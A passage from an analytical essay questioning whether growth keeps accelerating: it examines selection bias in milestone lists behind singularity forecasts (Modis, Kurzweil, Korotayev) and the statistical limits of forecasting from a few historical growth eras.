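Some of the apparent calming over the centuries may also come from better records, because random errors in annual estimates make an economy look more volatile than it was. *Growing, Shrinking, and Long Run Economic Performance* (Broadberry and Wallis, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, put Britain's average growth rate between 1700 and 1750 at 4.76% in years when the economy grew and −4.31% in years when it shrank. The newer figures are more than a third smaller in magnitude.

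They also find that farming's declining share of the British economy explains little of the calmer growth, even though farming is volatile. Population change and government efforts to stabilise the economy don't explain much of it either. They favour political stability as the explanation. Between 1875 and 2015, only 2% of governments in the 18 countries took power by irregular means such as a coup, compared with 23% elsewhere. But among middle-income countries since 1960, the richer ones had fewer political upheavals without having noticeably fewer contractions, so the link between political stability and calmer growth is incomplete.

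If Broadberry and Wallis are even roughly right, a period of stagnation in income per head is often one in which people make gains and then lose them. It ends when the losses become rare, and a country can make that change only once unless it first becomes unstable again. Fewer losses can also raise growth only so far. If every year from 1950 to 2008 had been an average good year in the 18 countries, income per head would have grown by about 3.1% a year instead of 2.55%. In the poorest countries, it would have grown by just under 4% instead of 0.85%. Explosive growth of 30% a year would require growth in good years to become roughly ten times faster, but in almost all of the 18 countries it was slower after 1950 than before.

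## Does the shrinking come from how events and periods are chosen?

Those who think the bursts had one cause and those who think they had many both treat the bursts and the gaps between them as facts about history. Some critics think the shrinking comes largely from how people choose events when they look back. We know and care more about recent centuries, so the events on any list of the most important ones will be closer together in recent centuries, even if important events have always come at the same rate.

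### Even spacing on a logarithmic timeline

A blog post, *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), turns this suspicion into a precise argument. It assumes that a list-maker wants to cover a very long period and also wants to include some events recent enough to interest readers. On an ordinary timeline of 10,000 years, the last century takes up only the final 1%. The usual solution is a logarithmic timeline, on which each equal step goes ten times further into the past. Suppose the list-maker spreads events evenly along it, one at each step:

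| Age of event (years) | Gap until the next event (years) | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| 100 | 90 | 90% |
| 10 | – | – |

Every gap is 90% of the age of the event that opens it, whatever the events were. More generally, if each event is k times as old as the next, an event that happened T years ago is followed by a gap of T − T/k years. One divided by that gap is

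rate = [k/(k − 1)] / T

This is Korotayev's formula for the milestone lists, with β equal to 1 and the list-maker's present as the singularity date. His value of C for Modis's list, 2.054, corresponds to a k of about 1.95, so someone who went roughly twice as far back for each successive event would reproduce his curve.

If someone in 1600 had made the list by choosing events 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years in the past, the events would date from 1590, 1500, 600 and about 8400 BCE. The gaps would again be 90, 900 and 9,000 years, and the curve would become infinite in 1600.

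Modis's real list comes close to this kind of spacing. In 2000, his entries since the start of farming were about 11,000, 4,900, 2,440, 1,440, 540, 225, 100, 50 and 5 years old. Each entry before 1950 was between 1.7 and 2.7 times as old as the next. The 1950 entry was ten times as old as the next, the internet, so a perfectly regular list-maker would have added something from around 1975 and perhaps the late 1980s. Without those entries, the final gap is long, which pushes the best-fitting date beyond 2000. The habit of spacing entries this way therefore explains the shape of the curve better than it explains the exact date of 2029. Modis may have been reluctant to judge the last few decades, or milestones may really have become less frequent.

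### The exchange over Kurzweil's chart

Kevin Drum, a blogger at the magazine Washington Monthly, noticed a related problem in September 2005. Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" graph plots the gap after each milestone against the number of years before the present, with both on logarithmic scales, and the points lie close to a straight line. The line stopped about 30 years before the book came out. In *The Singularity*, Drum extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Drum already agreed with Kurzweil that computers would become as intelligent as people.

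Any line of this kind gives a similar result. If gaps are about half as long as the time left before the zero point, they last about two weeks when a month is left. Kurzweil's zero point was the present, so anyone who chose events the same way would put inventions a week or two apart just before the date they drew the graph.

Kurzweil replied by email that a log-log line cannot be extended in this way, because a logarithmic scale of years before the present cannot reach into the future. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called the extension "utterly invalid" and wrote that such graphs were meant only to show that change had accelerated in the past. He would extend a trend only on a graph with a linear time axis, and only after checking that the technology would not hit a limit.

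He is right about the axis, but if the line can't be extended, a graph titled "Countdown to Singularity" doesn't support his date of 2045 or the premise that the gaps will keep shrinking. His more modest claim about the past is also doubtful, because choosing events that are evenly spaced on a logarithmic timeline produces the same line even when nothing has accelerated.

The milestones still wouldn't support the forecast if they were redrawn on an ordinary time axis. In the table above, the gaps become ten times shorter over 9,000 years and then ten times shorter again over 900 years, so they don't form a straight line to extend. Kurzweil instead proposes to extrapolate from how long inventions such as the telephone, television and mobile phone took to reach mass use. Those adoption times may be good evidence about communications technology, but they are not evidence from the milestones.

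The writer Kevin Kelly makes the objection more general in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on The Technium. He argues that any log-log graph of this kind puts the singularity at "now". In his example, Benjamin Franklin would have expected the singularity in 1800 if he had drawn the graph that year, and people drawing one in a thousand years will also think it is near.

Kelly argues in part that exponential growth looks the same from every point on the curve, so it can't single out a date. Kurzweil accepts this but replies that the same doubling matters more at a higher level. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 to 20,000 computers in a year, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the growth from 10 million to 20 million affected far more people.

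A hyperbola is different because its singularity date is the same for every observer. If milestones followed Korotayev's formula, they were about 110 years apart in 1800, and Franklin would have had no reason to expect a singularity that year. He would have expected one only if he had also filled his list with events from the previous few decades. Kelly's objection therefore works against Kurzweil's graph, which sets the zero point at the present. It works against Korotayev, who tries many possible dates, only if people choose too many recent events.

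### Other lists, other dates

Several writers have tried to show how easily this happens. *A Cute Gimmick* (2006), another blog post, imagines someone drawing up Kurzweil's chart in 1906. The entries are the printing press (450 years earlier), the steam engine (200), the railway (100), the telegraph (70), the telephone (30) and radio (12). The post jokingly puts the date when people would transcend biology at around 1945. Fitting Korotayev's formula to these dates, with β set to 1, gives about 1914, which is even closer to 1906.

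In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggests that a historian in 1525 might have listed European printing (about 1444), Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. If each gap were half as long as the last, the gaps would shrink to zero in 1540.

These lists were invented to demonstrate a point. They show that the method can produce a false alarm in any century, but not that people living in 1525 or 1906 would have picked those events.

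Schmidhuber openly acknowledges the same weakness in his own list, which places a major development near each of the dates 512, 256, 128 lifetimes and so on before 2040, counting a lifetime as 80 years. He warns readers that he was born in 1963 and would like to see the convergence, so he may have noticed patterns that suit him and ignored others. His entries are also broad. The entry for 1400, eight lifetimes before 2040, includes both the Mongol Empire and the Reformation. The empire's height and the start of the Reformation were each more than a century away from 1400, although he gives a margin of error of not much more than 10%, or about 64 years for this date.

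The choice of subject can reverse the forecast. In *Postscript Re* (Lanier 2000), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier points out that a pessimist could list Sputnik, the Apollo programme, the space shuttle and a run of failed Mars missions, and predict the end of space exploration. He also lists American independence, the Civil War, votes for women, the civil rights struggle, the anti-war movement, women's liberation, gay rights and animal rights. The gaps between these shrink in a way that predicts a singularity of moral progress in about 1969. Lanier was nine then, and remembers people being depressed when it did not arrive. These movements were real and did come faster, so a real acceleration can stop just as the curve becomes steep.

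### Can population data settle it?

Korotayev (2020), in *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, discusses this objection in terms of the Weber–Fechner law, a finding in psychology that how large a difference feels depends on its proportion to the starting level. You notice an extra kilogram far more in a two-kilogram bag than in a twenty-kilogram one. Similarly, the difference between 10 and 20 years ago feels as large as the difference between 1,000 and 2,000 years ago. Korotayev accepts that this bias can produce a hyperbolic series of milestones, but he concludes that the lists of Modis and Panov mainly reflect real acceleration.

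Korotayev's main evidence is world population, which researchers estimate without choosing memorable events. He compares it with the rate at which milestones arrive in the human part of Panov's list and finds a correlation of 0.997, where 1 would be a perfect match. For a separate list of technological changes, the correlation is 0.992. He also notes that Panov mentions major technological breakthroughs in seven of eight revolutions, so the list should follow technology, which should improve in proportion to population under Kremer's theory.

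Population data show that something real sped up before the 1970s, but the close match between population and the listed events adds much less evidence, because a biased list would match almost as well. Until the early 1970s, population was roughly proportional to 1 divided by the number of years left before 2027. Someone working around 2000 who spaced events evenly on a logarithmic timeline would get a rate of events proportional to 1 divided by the number of years before 2000. For dates up to 1950, these two curves are almost perfectly correlated, because the list-maker happened to live only a few decades before 2027.

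Korotayev's slides also show that world population grew about 2.8-fold between each of Panov's revolutions and the next, which has the same explanation. Panov had found that his phases shrink by a factor of 2.67, so the time left before the singularity also shrinks by about that factor at each step. If population is inversely proportional to the time left, it must grow by about the same factor. The figure of 2.8 therefore follows from the two curves and isn't a third piece of evidence for them.

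The list of technological changes isn't fully independent either, since Korotayev co-wrote the study it comes from. And population data only cover human history, a tiny part of the 4 billion years that Panov's list covers. For earlier times, Korotayev cites his research with the biologist Alexander Markov, which found a hyperbolic trend in the diversity of marine life over roughly the last 540 million years. Counting fossils doesn't require judging which events were important, but younger rocks generally preserve more fossils, so this record may also be biased towards the recent past.

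*Special Present* suggests that both explanations may be right. An earlier post argued that population growth could account for the faster arrival of breakthroughs over the last 2,000 years, at a rate of about two per century for every billion people. *Special Present* guesses, without testing it, that population is the main cause in that period and bias a smaller one. If that is correct, a forecaster would do better to study population directly, since the milestones would add little except some bias. Population growth has been slowing since 1968.

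### Do two independent lists rule out a shared habit?

Modis and Panov used different sources and did not know of each other's work, so copying is unlikely to explain their agreement. But they could still have shared the same habits in choosing events. Both were physicists, they published within about two years of each other, and both wanted to connect the distant past with their own time.

Their lists have few early events in common, yet β is almost exactly 1 for both. If both men spaced their events evenly on a logarithmic scale, β would be 1 whatever events they chose. Real acceleration would also explain the match, because two people who picked different events from an accelerating history would find the same curve. The second list is therefore good evidence that the pattern isn't peculiar to one man, but it can't be used to distinguish real acceleration from a habit both men shared.

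In 2012, Modis himself asked whether there had been any acceleration at all, in a passage he added to his book chapter over the editor's "vehement objections." Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would have heard of either. He wrote that fading memory would be enough to explain the exponential pattern.

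By 2025 Modis was less worried. He argues that people are unlikely to forget the greatest milestones, and that his forecasts depend mostly on the six since the Renaissance, a period too short for much forgetting. This is a fair reply to the claim that we forget old events, but it doesn't address the risk of overrating new ones, as happened with Facebook. AI may carry the same risk, since Modis added it to the list only two years after the date he gives for its arrival.

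His method may also create some of the regularity. To find his 14 milestones since the control of fire, he sorts events into time bins that widen by a constant factor going back in time, then dates the clusters. If one notable event happened every year, bins covering 10–20, 20–40, 40–80 and 80–160 years ago would have average dates of about 15, 30, 60 and 120 years ago. The gaps between these dates halve toward the present, even though the events happened at a steady rate.

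With all 128 events, Modis uses the peaks of clusters he sees in the data, so the effect should be weaker. With the 56 events that his sources mention at least twice, he takes one date from each occupied bin, which is very close to the example. The two versions put the next milestone in 2052 and 2050. Modis finds this agreement reassuring, but both versions use bins that widen in the same way, so it cannot show whether the bins affect the result.

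The updated list also contains little new independent judgement. Modis reused three sets of events from his original study, including 25 events he had compiled with a colleague. The main addition was 25 events from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. He also emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates, but he names only two laureates and two other scientists who suggested additions. All four had seen his list first, and each suggested only one or two events.

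### Who decides when an era begins?

Someone has to decide where a slow period ends and a burst begins, even when a forecast uses economic eras instead of a list of memorable inventions. Paul Christiano raised this problem when Garfinkel cited archaeological studies that linked surges in population to the start of "intensive agriculture". Christiano could not find a specific technology or social change that the term referred to. In most cases, people in the region had already been farming, and the studies did not explain why intensive farming started when it did. The researchers seemed to have dated its start by when output began to rise faster.

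Suppose people in a region begin to irrigate in 6000 BCE and their population takes off after 4000 BCE. If you date the start of intensive farming by when population took off, it will always come just before a burst of growth. If you decide beforehand to date it from the first irrigation, you will find a delay of 2,000 years and might doubt that irrigation caused the burst.

Christiano suspects that something similar happens with the great revolutions. Growth may speed up at random, and people may pick out the fast periods afterwards and call them revolutions. He thinks forecasters take the model of three exponential eras seriously mainly because of a "folk sense" that farming and industry were sudden changes. If people call the times of fast growth bursts, the periods between them will be slow by definition, so the argument's first premise will be true of almost any uneven record.

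This kind of dating does not by itself make the slow periods shorter, but dividing recent history more finely than early history can. Schmidhuber's list has three industrial revolutions, placed at 1720, 1880 and 2000, but only one entry for the invention of agriculture. Dividing the history of farming as finely might add separate entries for irrigation, the plough and iron tools, while treating industry as broadly as farming would leave a single industrial era that has not ended, with no short gaps within it.

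Hanson's approach is better in this respect, because he estimates the dates of his eras from world product. He still had to choose how many eras to include, and including one more moved the date when industry begins to dominate from 2020 to 1903. Garfinkel's description of industrial society suggests another approach, since historians can date the spread of fossil fuels or organised research without looking at growth. These markers would not all give the same date, but nobody would have chosen them to fit the growth curve.

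Henry Adams's forecast is an extreme example of a date that depends on where a period's boundary is drawn. In a 1909 essay, printed in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, he assumed that the length of each phase of human thought, in years, is the square root of the length of the previous one. He dated the "mechanical" phase from 1600 to 1900. From those 300 years, he calculated that an "electric" phase would last about 17.5 years and an "ethereal" one about four, so thought would reach its limit in 1921. The phase before the mechanical one fits the rule perfectly because Adams calculated its length, 90,000 years, by squaring 300.

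He also considered ending the mechanical phase in about 1870, when the invention of the dynamo turned people's attention to electricity. By his rule, thought would then have reached its limit in about 1890, almost twenty years before he wrote the essay. If the phase lasted until 2000 instead, the limit would come in about 2025, which is close to Korotayev's 2027 only by coincidence. In each case the later phases last only 20 to 25 years in total, so the forecast always falls shortly after the date chosen for the end of the mechanical phase.

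### What a fair test would need

A better list would start with written criteria, chosen before anyone looked at the dates. People who didn't know the purpose of the study could then apply them to every period. The criteria would have to specify how much detail to use. The post *A Cute Gimmick* criticizes Kurzweil for counting the telephone, electricity and radio as one event. It argues that listing them separately, about 15 years apart, would spoil the straight line, and that major inventions have arguably come every 15 to 20 years since the Industrial Revolution. *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* itself says that few well-grounded studies describe technological development systematically and consistently.

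Lists actually compiled in earlier centuries would be more revealing, because the two explanations make different predictions about them. If milestones followed Korotayev's formula, they were about 210 years apart in 1600, so an unbiased list from that year should not be crowded at the end. A list-maker with the logarithmic habit would include several events from the previous century. If bias is the main cause, lists from 1600, 1700, 1800 and 1900 should each give a singularity date close to the year the list was written. If the acceleration is real, the dates should stay near 2029, apart from random error, and older and newer lists should include similar numbers of important events for the periods they both cover.

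The comparison would be difficult because writers in 1600 knew nothing about the origin of life or the age of the Earth, and many would have ranked religious events above inventions. Researchers could reduce the problem by comparing only one kind of event, such as new technology, over the centuries that every list covers.

Measuring population, output or energy use avoids the problem of choosing memorable events, though someone still has to choose what to measure. It also leaves far fewer gaps to compare, because the only widely accepted bursts of growth in population and output came with farming and industry.

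## How much can a handful of cases tell?

Population and output provide fewer cases than a list of milestones, but they are measurable, so a forecaster can calculate how far wrong a forecast based on them could be. The margin of error depends heavily on how many past eras the forecaster counts and how fast population or output grew in each.

### Could the gaps have shrunk by chance?

In 1947, François Meyer proposed a law of acceleration for natural and human history, which Roodman says may have been the first of its kind. For human history, Meyer used four dates when development sped up: 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 and 1750. The gaps between them are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, so each gap is about 40% as long as the one before. At the same ratio, the next gap would have ended in about 2010.

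Three unrelated gaps can fall in six orders, and only one runs from longest to shortest, so they would shrink every time by chance in one case out of six. Four gaps, as in Hawkins's list of mindsteps, would do so in one case out of 24. Results this likely to occur by chance don't establish a pattern, especially when people can choose what to list. Someone who looked at ten unrelated subjects, with three gaps in each, would have an 84% chance of finding at least one in which the gaps kept shrinking.

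The record of human growth eras contains even fewer cases. Only the hunting and farming eras are complete, and with two eras there is a one in two chance that the second would be shorter without any underlying trend. The industrial era has been shorter than either so far, but it hasn't ended.

However, this test ignores the size of the change. In Hanson's blended model, the hunting era lasted about 290 times as long as the farming era. If bursts arrived at random at a constant average rate, the chance of one gap being at least 290 times as long as the next would be 1 in 291, so luck is a poor explanation for a change this large. Something else made the eras shorter, most obviously faster growth. But one large change doesn't show that another will follow, even if luck is unlikely to explain the first.

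### A prediction interval for the next speed-up

Hanson measures each speed-up by how many times the doubling time halved. If the doubling time falls from 80 years to 10, it has halved three times and growth is eight times faster. In the blended model, the doubling time halved 7.3 times from animal brains to hunting, 7.9 times from hunting to farming and 7.2 times from farming to industry.

Hanson applied each of these to the current doubling time and got a range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. This range is too narrow even if the past speed-ups are a fair sample. When four values come from the same distribution, the fourth has a 50% chance of being the largest or the smallest, and so of falling outside the range of the other three.

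A prediction interval allows for this. The formula for a 90% interval is

average ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of past values and s is their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are. The multiplier t is larger when there are fewer values, because they give a less reliable estimate of the true spread. It is 2.35 for four values, 2.92 for three and 6.31 for two. The formula assumes that the values are independent and follow a bell curve.

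For the blended model, the calculation is:

1. The average of 7.3, 7.9 and 7.2 is 7.47, and the standard deviation is 0.38.
2. The margin on either side is 2.92 × 0.38 × √(1 + 1/3), or about 1.28.
3. The next speed-up should therefore be between 6.2 and 8.7 halvings, which would make growth roughly 73 to 430 times faster.
4. The model's current doubling time is 6.3 years, or about 2,300 days. Dividing this by 73 and by 430 gives a next doubling time of about 5 to 31 days.

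This interval is narrow because the three values happen to be close together, which is weak evidence that speed-ups are always similar. If the true standard deviation were 1 instead of 0.38, three values would still be this close about 13% of the time. One of the three values compares animal brains with the human economy. Without it, the interval widens to between 21 hours and 174 days.

The table gives the same calculation for other choices. The third row replaces the 6.3-year doubling time, which the world economy has never reached, with the 15 years that economists had observed when Hanson wrote the paper.

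| Speed-ups used, in halvings | Current doubling time | 90% interval, in halvings | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended model: 7.3, 7.9, 7.2 | 6.3 years | 6.2 to 8.7 | 5 to 31 days |
| Blended, without brain size: 7.9, 7.2 | 6.3 years | 3.7 to 11.4 | 21 hours to 174 days |
| Blended, with the observed doubling time: 7.3, 7.9, 5.9 | 15 years | 3.6 to 10.5 | 4 days to 15 months |
| Sum of four terms: 7.2, 8.1, 3.9, 1.9 | 15 years | −2.3 to 12.9 | 18 hours to 75 years |
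| Sum, without brain size: 8.1, 3.9, 1.9 | 15 years | −6.0 to 15.3 | 3 hours to 980 years |

A negative number of halvings means growth slows. In the fourth row, the doubling time could rise from 15 years to 75. On the same assumptions, the next era has about a 10% chance of slower growth than the present one and about a 77% chance of explosive growth. Both figures assume there will be another era.

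The two models fit history almost equally well, and the sum of four terms did better when Hanson tested both on the twentieth century. So there is no good historical reason to prefer the interval of 5 to 31 days over the interval of 18 hours to 75 years.

The sum of four terms can also be read as a series of shrinking speed-ups. Its last three are 8.1, 3.9 and 1.9 halvings of the doubling time, each about half as large as the one before. If they kept shrinking like this, the next doubling time would be about eight years. Further speed-ups would never bring it below about four years, which is growth of about 19% a year, so growth would never become explosive. Three numbers are too few to establish this pattern either, but it fits them at least as well as the assumption that every speed-up comes from the same distribution.

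The same formula gives a rough check on whether a new era is overdue. In the blended model, hunting lasted 8.9 doublings and farming 7.6. The 90% interval from those two values is about 1 to 15 doublings. Industry had gone through 9.2 by 2000, well within that range.

### Why the true uncertainty is larger

These intervals account for the small number of cases, but not for errors in the model that produced the cases. As Roodman told Garfinkel, a good fit means little unless the modeller specifies how actual growth can differ from the curve. Roodman reviewed earlier work on long-run growth and found that most papers described their methods loosely and gave no standard errors.

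The comparison between Hanson's two models depends heavily on whether their errors are independent. On a logarithmic scale, the blended model's total squared error is 8.5% smaller than that of the sum of four terms. If the errors at all 54 dates were independent and followed a bell curve, the data would favour the blended model by about 11 to 1. But Hanson notes that the main errors in the sum of four terms look like fluctuations lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years, so errors at neighbouring dates are probably related. If the 54 errors contain only as much information as 10 independent ones, the ratio falls to about 1.6 to 1.

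Roodman shows that Kremer's statistical method is inconsistent. It assumes the same kind of error in a ten-year growth rate as in a five-year one. But in an accelerating economy, five lucky years make the economy larger, which speeds up growth in the next five. Small shocks can therefore build up into extreme outcomes more often than Kremer's method allows. Roodman's own model corrects this.

Another problem is that extra parameters, the numbers a modeller can adjust to fit the data, make each version of a model less probable at the outset. In the discussion under Garfinkel's review, Christiano pointed out that it isn't enough to ask how well the best version of a three-era model fits. Suppose you think a model with one parameter and a model with three are equally likely, and that each parameter has ten possible values. The simpler model has 10 versions, each with a probability of 5%. The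 three-parameter model has 1,000, each with a probability of 0.05%. Its best version has to fit 100 times better than the best simple one to end up equally probable.

Another participant accepted this, but replied that the general claim that history contains a few large shifts can be likely even if each specific version is unlikely. That seems right. The general claim is enough to make another shift plausible, but predicting a doubling time in days requires one of the specific versions.

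The speed-ups are also not independent, because farming's doubling time is the end point of one and the starting point of the next. Any error in it makes one speed-up too large and the other too small. In the blended model it is 909 years. If the true figure was about 1,800 years, which is close to the doubling time in De Long's population figures before year 1, the speed-ups of 7.9 and 7.2 halvings become 6.9 and 8.2. The interval for the next doubling time then widens from 5–31 days to 3–62 days.

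The transitions may also depend on one another. Industry developed in societies that already had cities, trade and writing, which arose after farming spread. The second transition is therefore more like a later step in one process than a new draw from the same distribution. If so, the earlier steps may be a poor guide to the next. This is a version of Popper's objection to extending trends without knowing the conditions they depend on.

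### What a few cases can still support

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating probabilities when you have very little evidence. His rule of succession states that if something has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it will happen in the next trial is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that every probability from 0% to 100% was equally plausible at the start. It never gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, however one-sided the record is.

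All three changes of era in Hanson's blended model were speed-ups, so the rule gives an 80% chance that the next one will be too. Leaving out the growth of animal brains reduces this to 75%. Both figures apply only if a new era begins, and they don't measure how likely that is.

Estimating when a new era will begin is harder, because the answer depends on what counts as a trial. The blended model has two transitions between human eras in about 20,000 centuries. If each century is a trial, the chance of a transition in the next century is about 1 in 6,700. The same history contains about 26 doublings of world product. If each doubling is a trial, the chance is about 11% for the next doubling and 41% for the next five, which would take a century at the present growth rate.

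Doublings seem a better unit than years. If every century had the same chance of a transition, it would be a remarkable coincidence for both to fall in the last 7,000 of 2 million years. Counted in doublings, they come after about 9 and 17 out of 26, which isn't surprising. But counting in doublings assumes that larger and faster-growing economies change more often, which is part of what the argument is meant to show.

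Davidson defends a less precise conclusion, which he calls the "ignorance story". It applies to people who don't trust the usual explanations of why growth sped up over the last 10,000 years, or why income per head in the most advanced countries has grown steadily for about 150 years. Someone who doesn't know what caused either pattern should give some probability to each continuing, and some to growth following a different path.

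Davidson thinks people who accept Hanson's account should also accept this conclusion. The transitions may follow no pattern, and a few examples would be unlikely to reveal one even if it existed. Hanson's dates are therefore very uncertain. But to rule out explosive growth, you would have to be confident that there will be no more transitions. Being unable to imagine what might cause one isn't a good enough reason for that confidence, since people in 1600 may have been unable to imagine modern industry.

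He replies similarly to the objection that growth of 30% a year is far outside anything yet observed. In Roodman's data, growth in world product first exceeded 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Each time, anyone who assumed growth would stay within its previous range would eventually have been wrong.

The shrinking periods of stagnation are a good argument against ruling out faster growth, but not for expecting it on a particular schedule. The two tenfold increases in the growth rate took about 6,400 and 500 years. If the next had been shorter in the same proportion, growth would have reached 30% by the 1940s.

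### Drawing the future from past changes in growth

Davidson also built a simple model that turns past changes in the growth rate into probabilities. It splits history since 10,000 BCE into periods in which world product grew 1.6-fold, then divides each period's growth rate by the previous period's to get a multiplier. A rise from 2% to 3%, for instance, gives a multiplier of 1.5. To simulate the future, the model picks one of these multipliers at random, applies it to the latest growth rate, and repeats. It is more likely to pick recent multipliers than ancient ones.

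On average, the growth rate has risen by about 40% each time world product doubled. If growth started at 3.5% a year and rose by exactly that much with each future doubling, it would pass 30% after seven doublings, or about 65 years. The random draws give a much wider range of dates. With Davidson's preferred settings, there is a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2036, a 50% chance by 2093 and a 70% chance by 2200, and in 15% of the draws it never happens.

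As Davidson explains, Roodman's model gives a median date about 50 years earlier mainly because it treats slow growth since 2000 as temporary bad luck and projects a quick return to a higher path. In Davidson's model, each future growth rate builds on the current one, so a slow period has a lasting effect. He thinks the truth is probably in between.

The model draws on about 20 past changes, but they all come from one history, and the older ones rely on the same uncertain population estimates as before. The forecast also depends on how much less weight older changes get. Davidson's preferred setting gives a change in 1820 about half the weight of one in 2000. Lowering that weight to 5% would delay the median date by almost two centuries compared with weighting all changes equally, though he considers such a low weight unreasonable.

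Forecasters who use only data since 1900 reach a very different conclusion. Davidson describes two statistical forecasts that project average growth of about 2% a year to 2100, with a standard deviation of about 1%. Explosive growth would then be more than 25 standard deviations from the average, which would make it practically impossible. But both assume growth varies around a constant long-run average, so they can't be used to test whether that average might change.

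Davidson's overall estimate is about a 30% chance that explosive growth begins by 2100. He bases it on economic theory and his views about AI as well as the historical record. He says that on a different day he might have said 15% or 60%.

### Do countries provide a larger sample?

One way to get more cases is to study countries instead of the world. In *Growth Accelerations*, the economists Ricardo Hausmann, Lant Pritchett and Dani Rodrik compared more than 80 national accelerations but could not find signs that reliably predicted them. The vast majority were unrelated to the factors economists normally use to explain growth, and most economic reforms did not lead to an acceleration.

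In a later paper, *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, Pritchett and Summers (2014) studied how long fast growth lasts. They correlated countries' growth in income per head in one decade with their growth in the next, using up to 142 countries. A correlation of 1 would mean that differences in growth between countries persisted perfectly, and 0 would mean that past growth did not help predict later growth.

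| Periods compared | Correlation | Share of later variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s and 1960s | 0.36 | 13% |
| 1960s and 1970s | 0.34 | 12% |
| 1970s and 1980s | 0.34 | 11% |
| 1980s and 1990s | 0.36 | 13% |
| 1990s and 2000s | 0.24 | 6% |
| 1970s and 2000s | −0.02 | 0.1% |

Using longer periods makes past growth only a little better at predicting later growth. Across adjacent 20-year periods, past growth explains between 7% and 21% of the variation in countries' later growth. Countries that grow unusually fast or slowly therefore tend to move back towards the average, a pattern called regression to the mean. Pritchett and Summers's simplest equation for the 2000s predicts that a country that grew by 9% a year in one decade will grow by about 4% a year in the next.

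Pritchett and Summers blame some famous forecasting mistakes on ignoring this. In his 1961 economics textbook, Paul Samuelson gave the Soviet Union a substantial chance of overtaking the American economy by the 1980s. Until the end of the 1980s, many people expected Japan to keep outgrowing its rivals. A decade before Pritchett and Summers wrote, many forecasters were gloomy about Africa, which went on to produce most of the world's fastest-growing countries.

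Pritchett and Summers also find that growth in developing countries often changes suddenly and by a large amount. Forecasts that assume a smooth trend with small fluctuations can therefore give ranges that are much too narrow. This is a useful warning for world forecasts too, but for several reasons, growth in individual countries may not be a good guide to growth in the world as a whole.

Their results show that a country growing faster than average will probably lose much of its lead in growth rate. But the forecasts from shrinking stagnation are about the world average, which could rise or fall even as every country regressed towards it. The data also begin in 1950, so they cover a single era by Hanson's definition, and none of the national accelerations in them shows what happens when the whole world moves to a new way of growing.

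Countries also share ideas, so 142 countries are not 142 independent experiments. Davidson quotes the economist Charles Jones, who points out that Belgium's growth doesn't come mainly from ideas invented by Belgians. An ideal test of whether larger economies generate faster growth would compare economies that can't learn from one another. Kremer's five isolated regions come closest to that.

The national evidence is most useful for judging how uncertain a forecaster should be. Economists with modern statistics and dozens of cases have struggled to predict when a country's growth will change. A forecaster with only two or three transitions in world growth, dated from rough population estimates, should expect to do worse.

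### Calling the end of a trend too early

A small sample makes it just as hard to show that an acceleration has ended. A dispute in 2026 about AI progress is a recent example. The research organisation METR had measured the length of software tasks that AI models could complete about half the time, with length defined as the time a human expert takes. It found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and projected that the growth would continue.

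In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani challenged this in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted an S-curve to the results for 15 leading models and found that its turning point, where growth begins to slow, was 6 June 2025. Only three of the 15 models came out after that date.

The type of S-curve they used is at half its ceiling at the turning point, so their fit left room for only one more doubling after June 2025. At METR's rate, that doubling would take about seven months. This made the forecast unusually bold and easy to test.

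The S-curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve. But Ge and colleagues warn that this isn't a fair comparison, because they chose their curve to minimise errors in task length, while METR minimised errors in its logarithm. Task lengths grow so quickly that a few recent models account for most of the error in the raw numbers. Their curve could therefore fit the latest results closely without describing the whole trend better.

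To explain why progress might level off, they also built a second model. It multiplied an S-curve for basic abilities by another for reasoning, the step-by-step problem-solving that companies began training models to do in 2024. They estimated that basic abilities had passed their turning point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. Overall progress would then level off unless there was another breakthrough. They presented this as a plausible alternative to METR's forecast, but accepted that continued exponential growth was also plausible.

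The forecast soon failed. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-curve), the blogger Scott Alexander reports that the next model released after the analysis did not follow the flattening curve. He compares the paper with repeated official forecasts that yearly additions of solar power would level off, even as they kept growing. United Nations forecasters made a similar mistake when they repeatedly expected falling birth rates to stabilise.

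Alexander accepts that every exponential trend must end. The air speed record, for example, rose through several generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. But he objects to assuming that a trend will bend just when somebody analyses it. To predict the end, you need to understand what drives the trend, as an engineer might when calculating an engine's top speed.

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander recommends starting with Lindy's law when you don't understand what is causing a trend. Lindy's law is the rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. In his version, a trend that has lasted *a* years has an *a*/(*a* + *t*) chance of lasting at least another *t* years. Rapid AI progress had lasted about seven years, so the chance of it ending within two more was 2/9, or 22%.

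The same formula gives a one in three chance that the 150-year record of steady growth in the most advanced countries will end within another 75 years, though it can't show whether growth would then speed up or slow down. The formula is a cautious starting point, but it would have been a poor guide before the Industrial Revolution. By 1700, farming had dominated for about 6,500 years, so Lindy's law would have given only a 3% chance of a new era within the next 200 years. Lindy's law measures time in years, as does Laplace's rule with centuries as trials. That works badly if change comes faster as the economy grows.

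## Does the slowdown since the 1960s break the pattern?

Growth in world population and output has now stayed below its peak for more than fifty years, which is better evidence that the acceleration has ended than a few months of data would be. One well-known forecast assumed that population growth would keep speeding up, and the date it gave, 13 November 2026, has just passed.

### The doomsday equation

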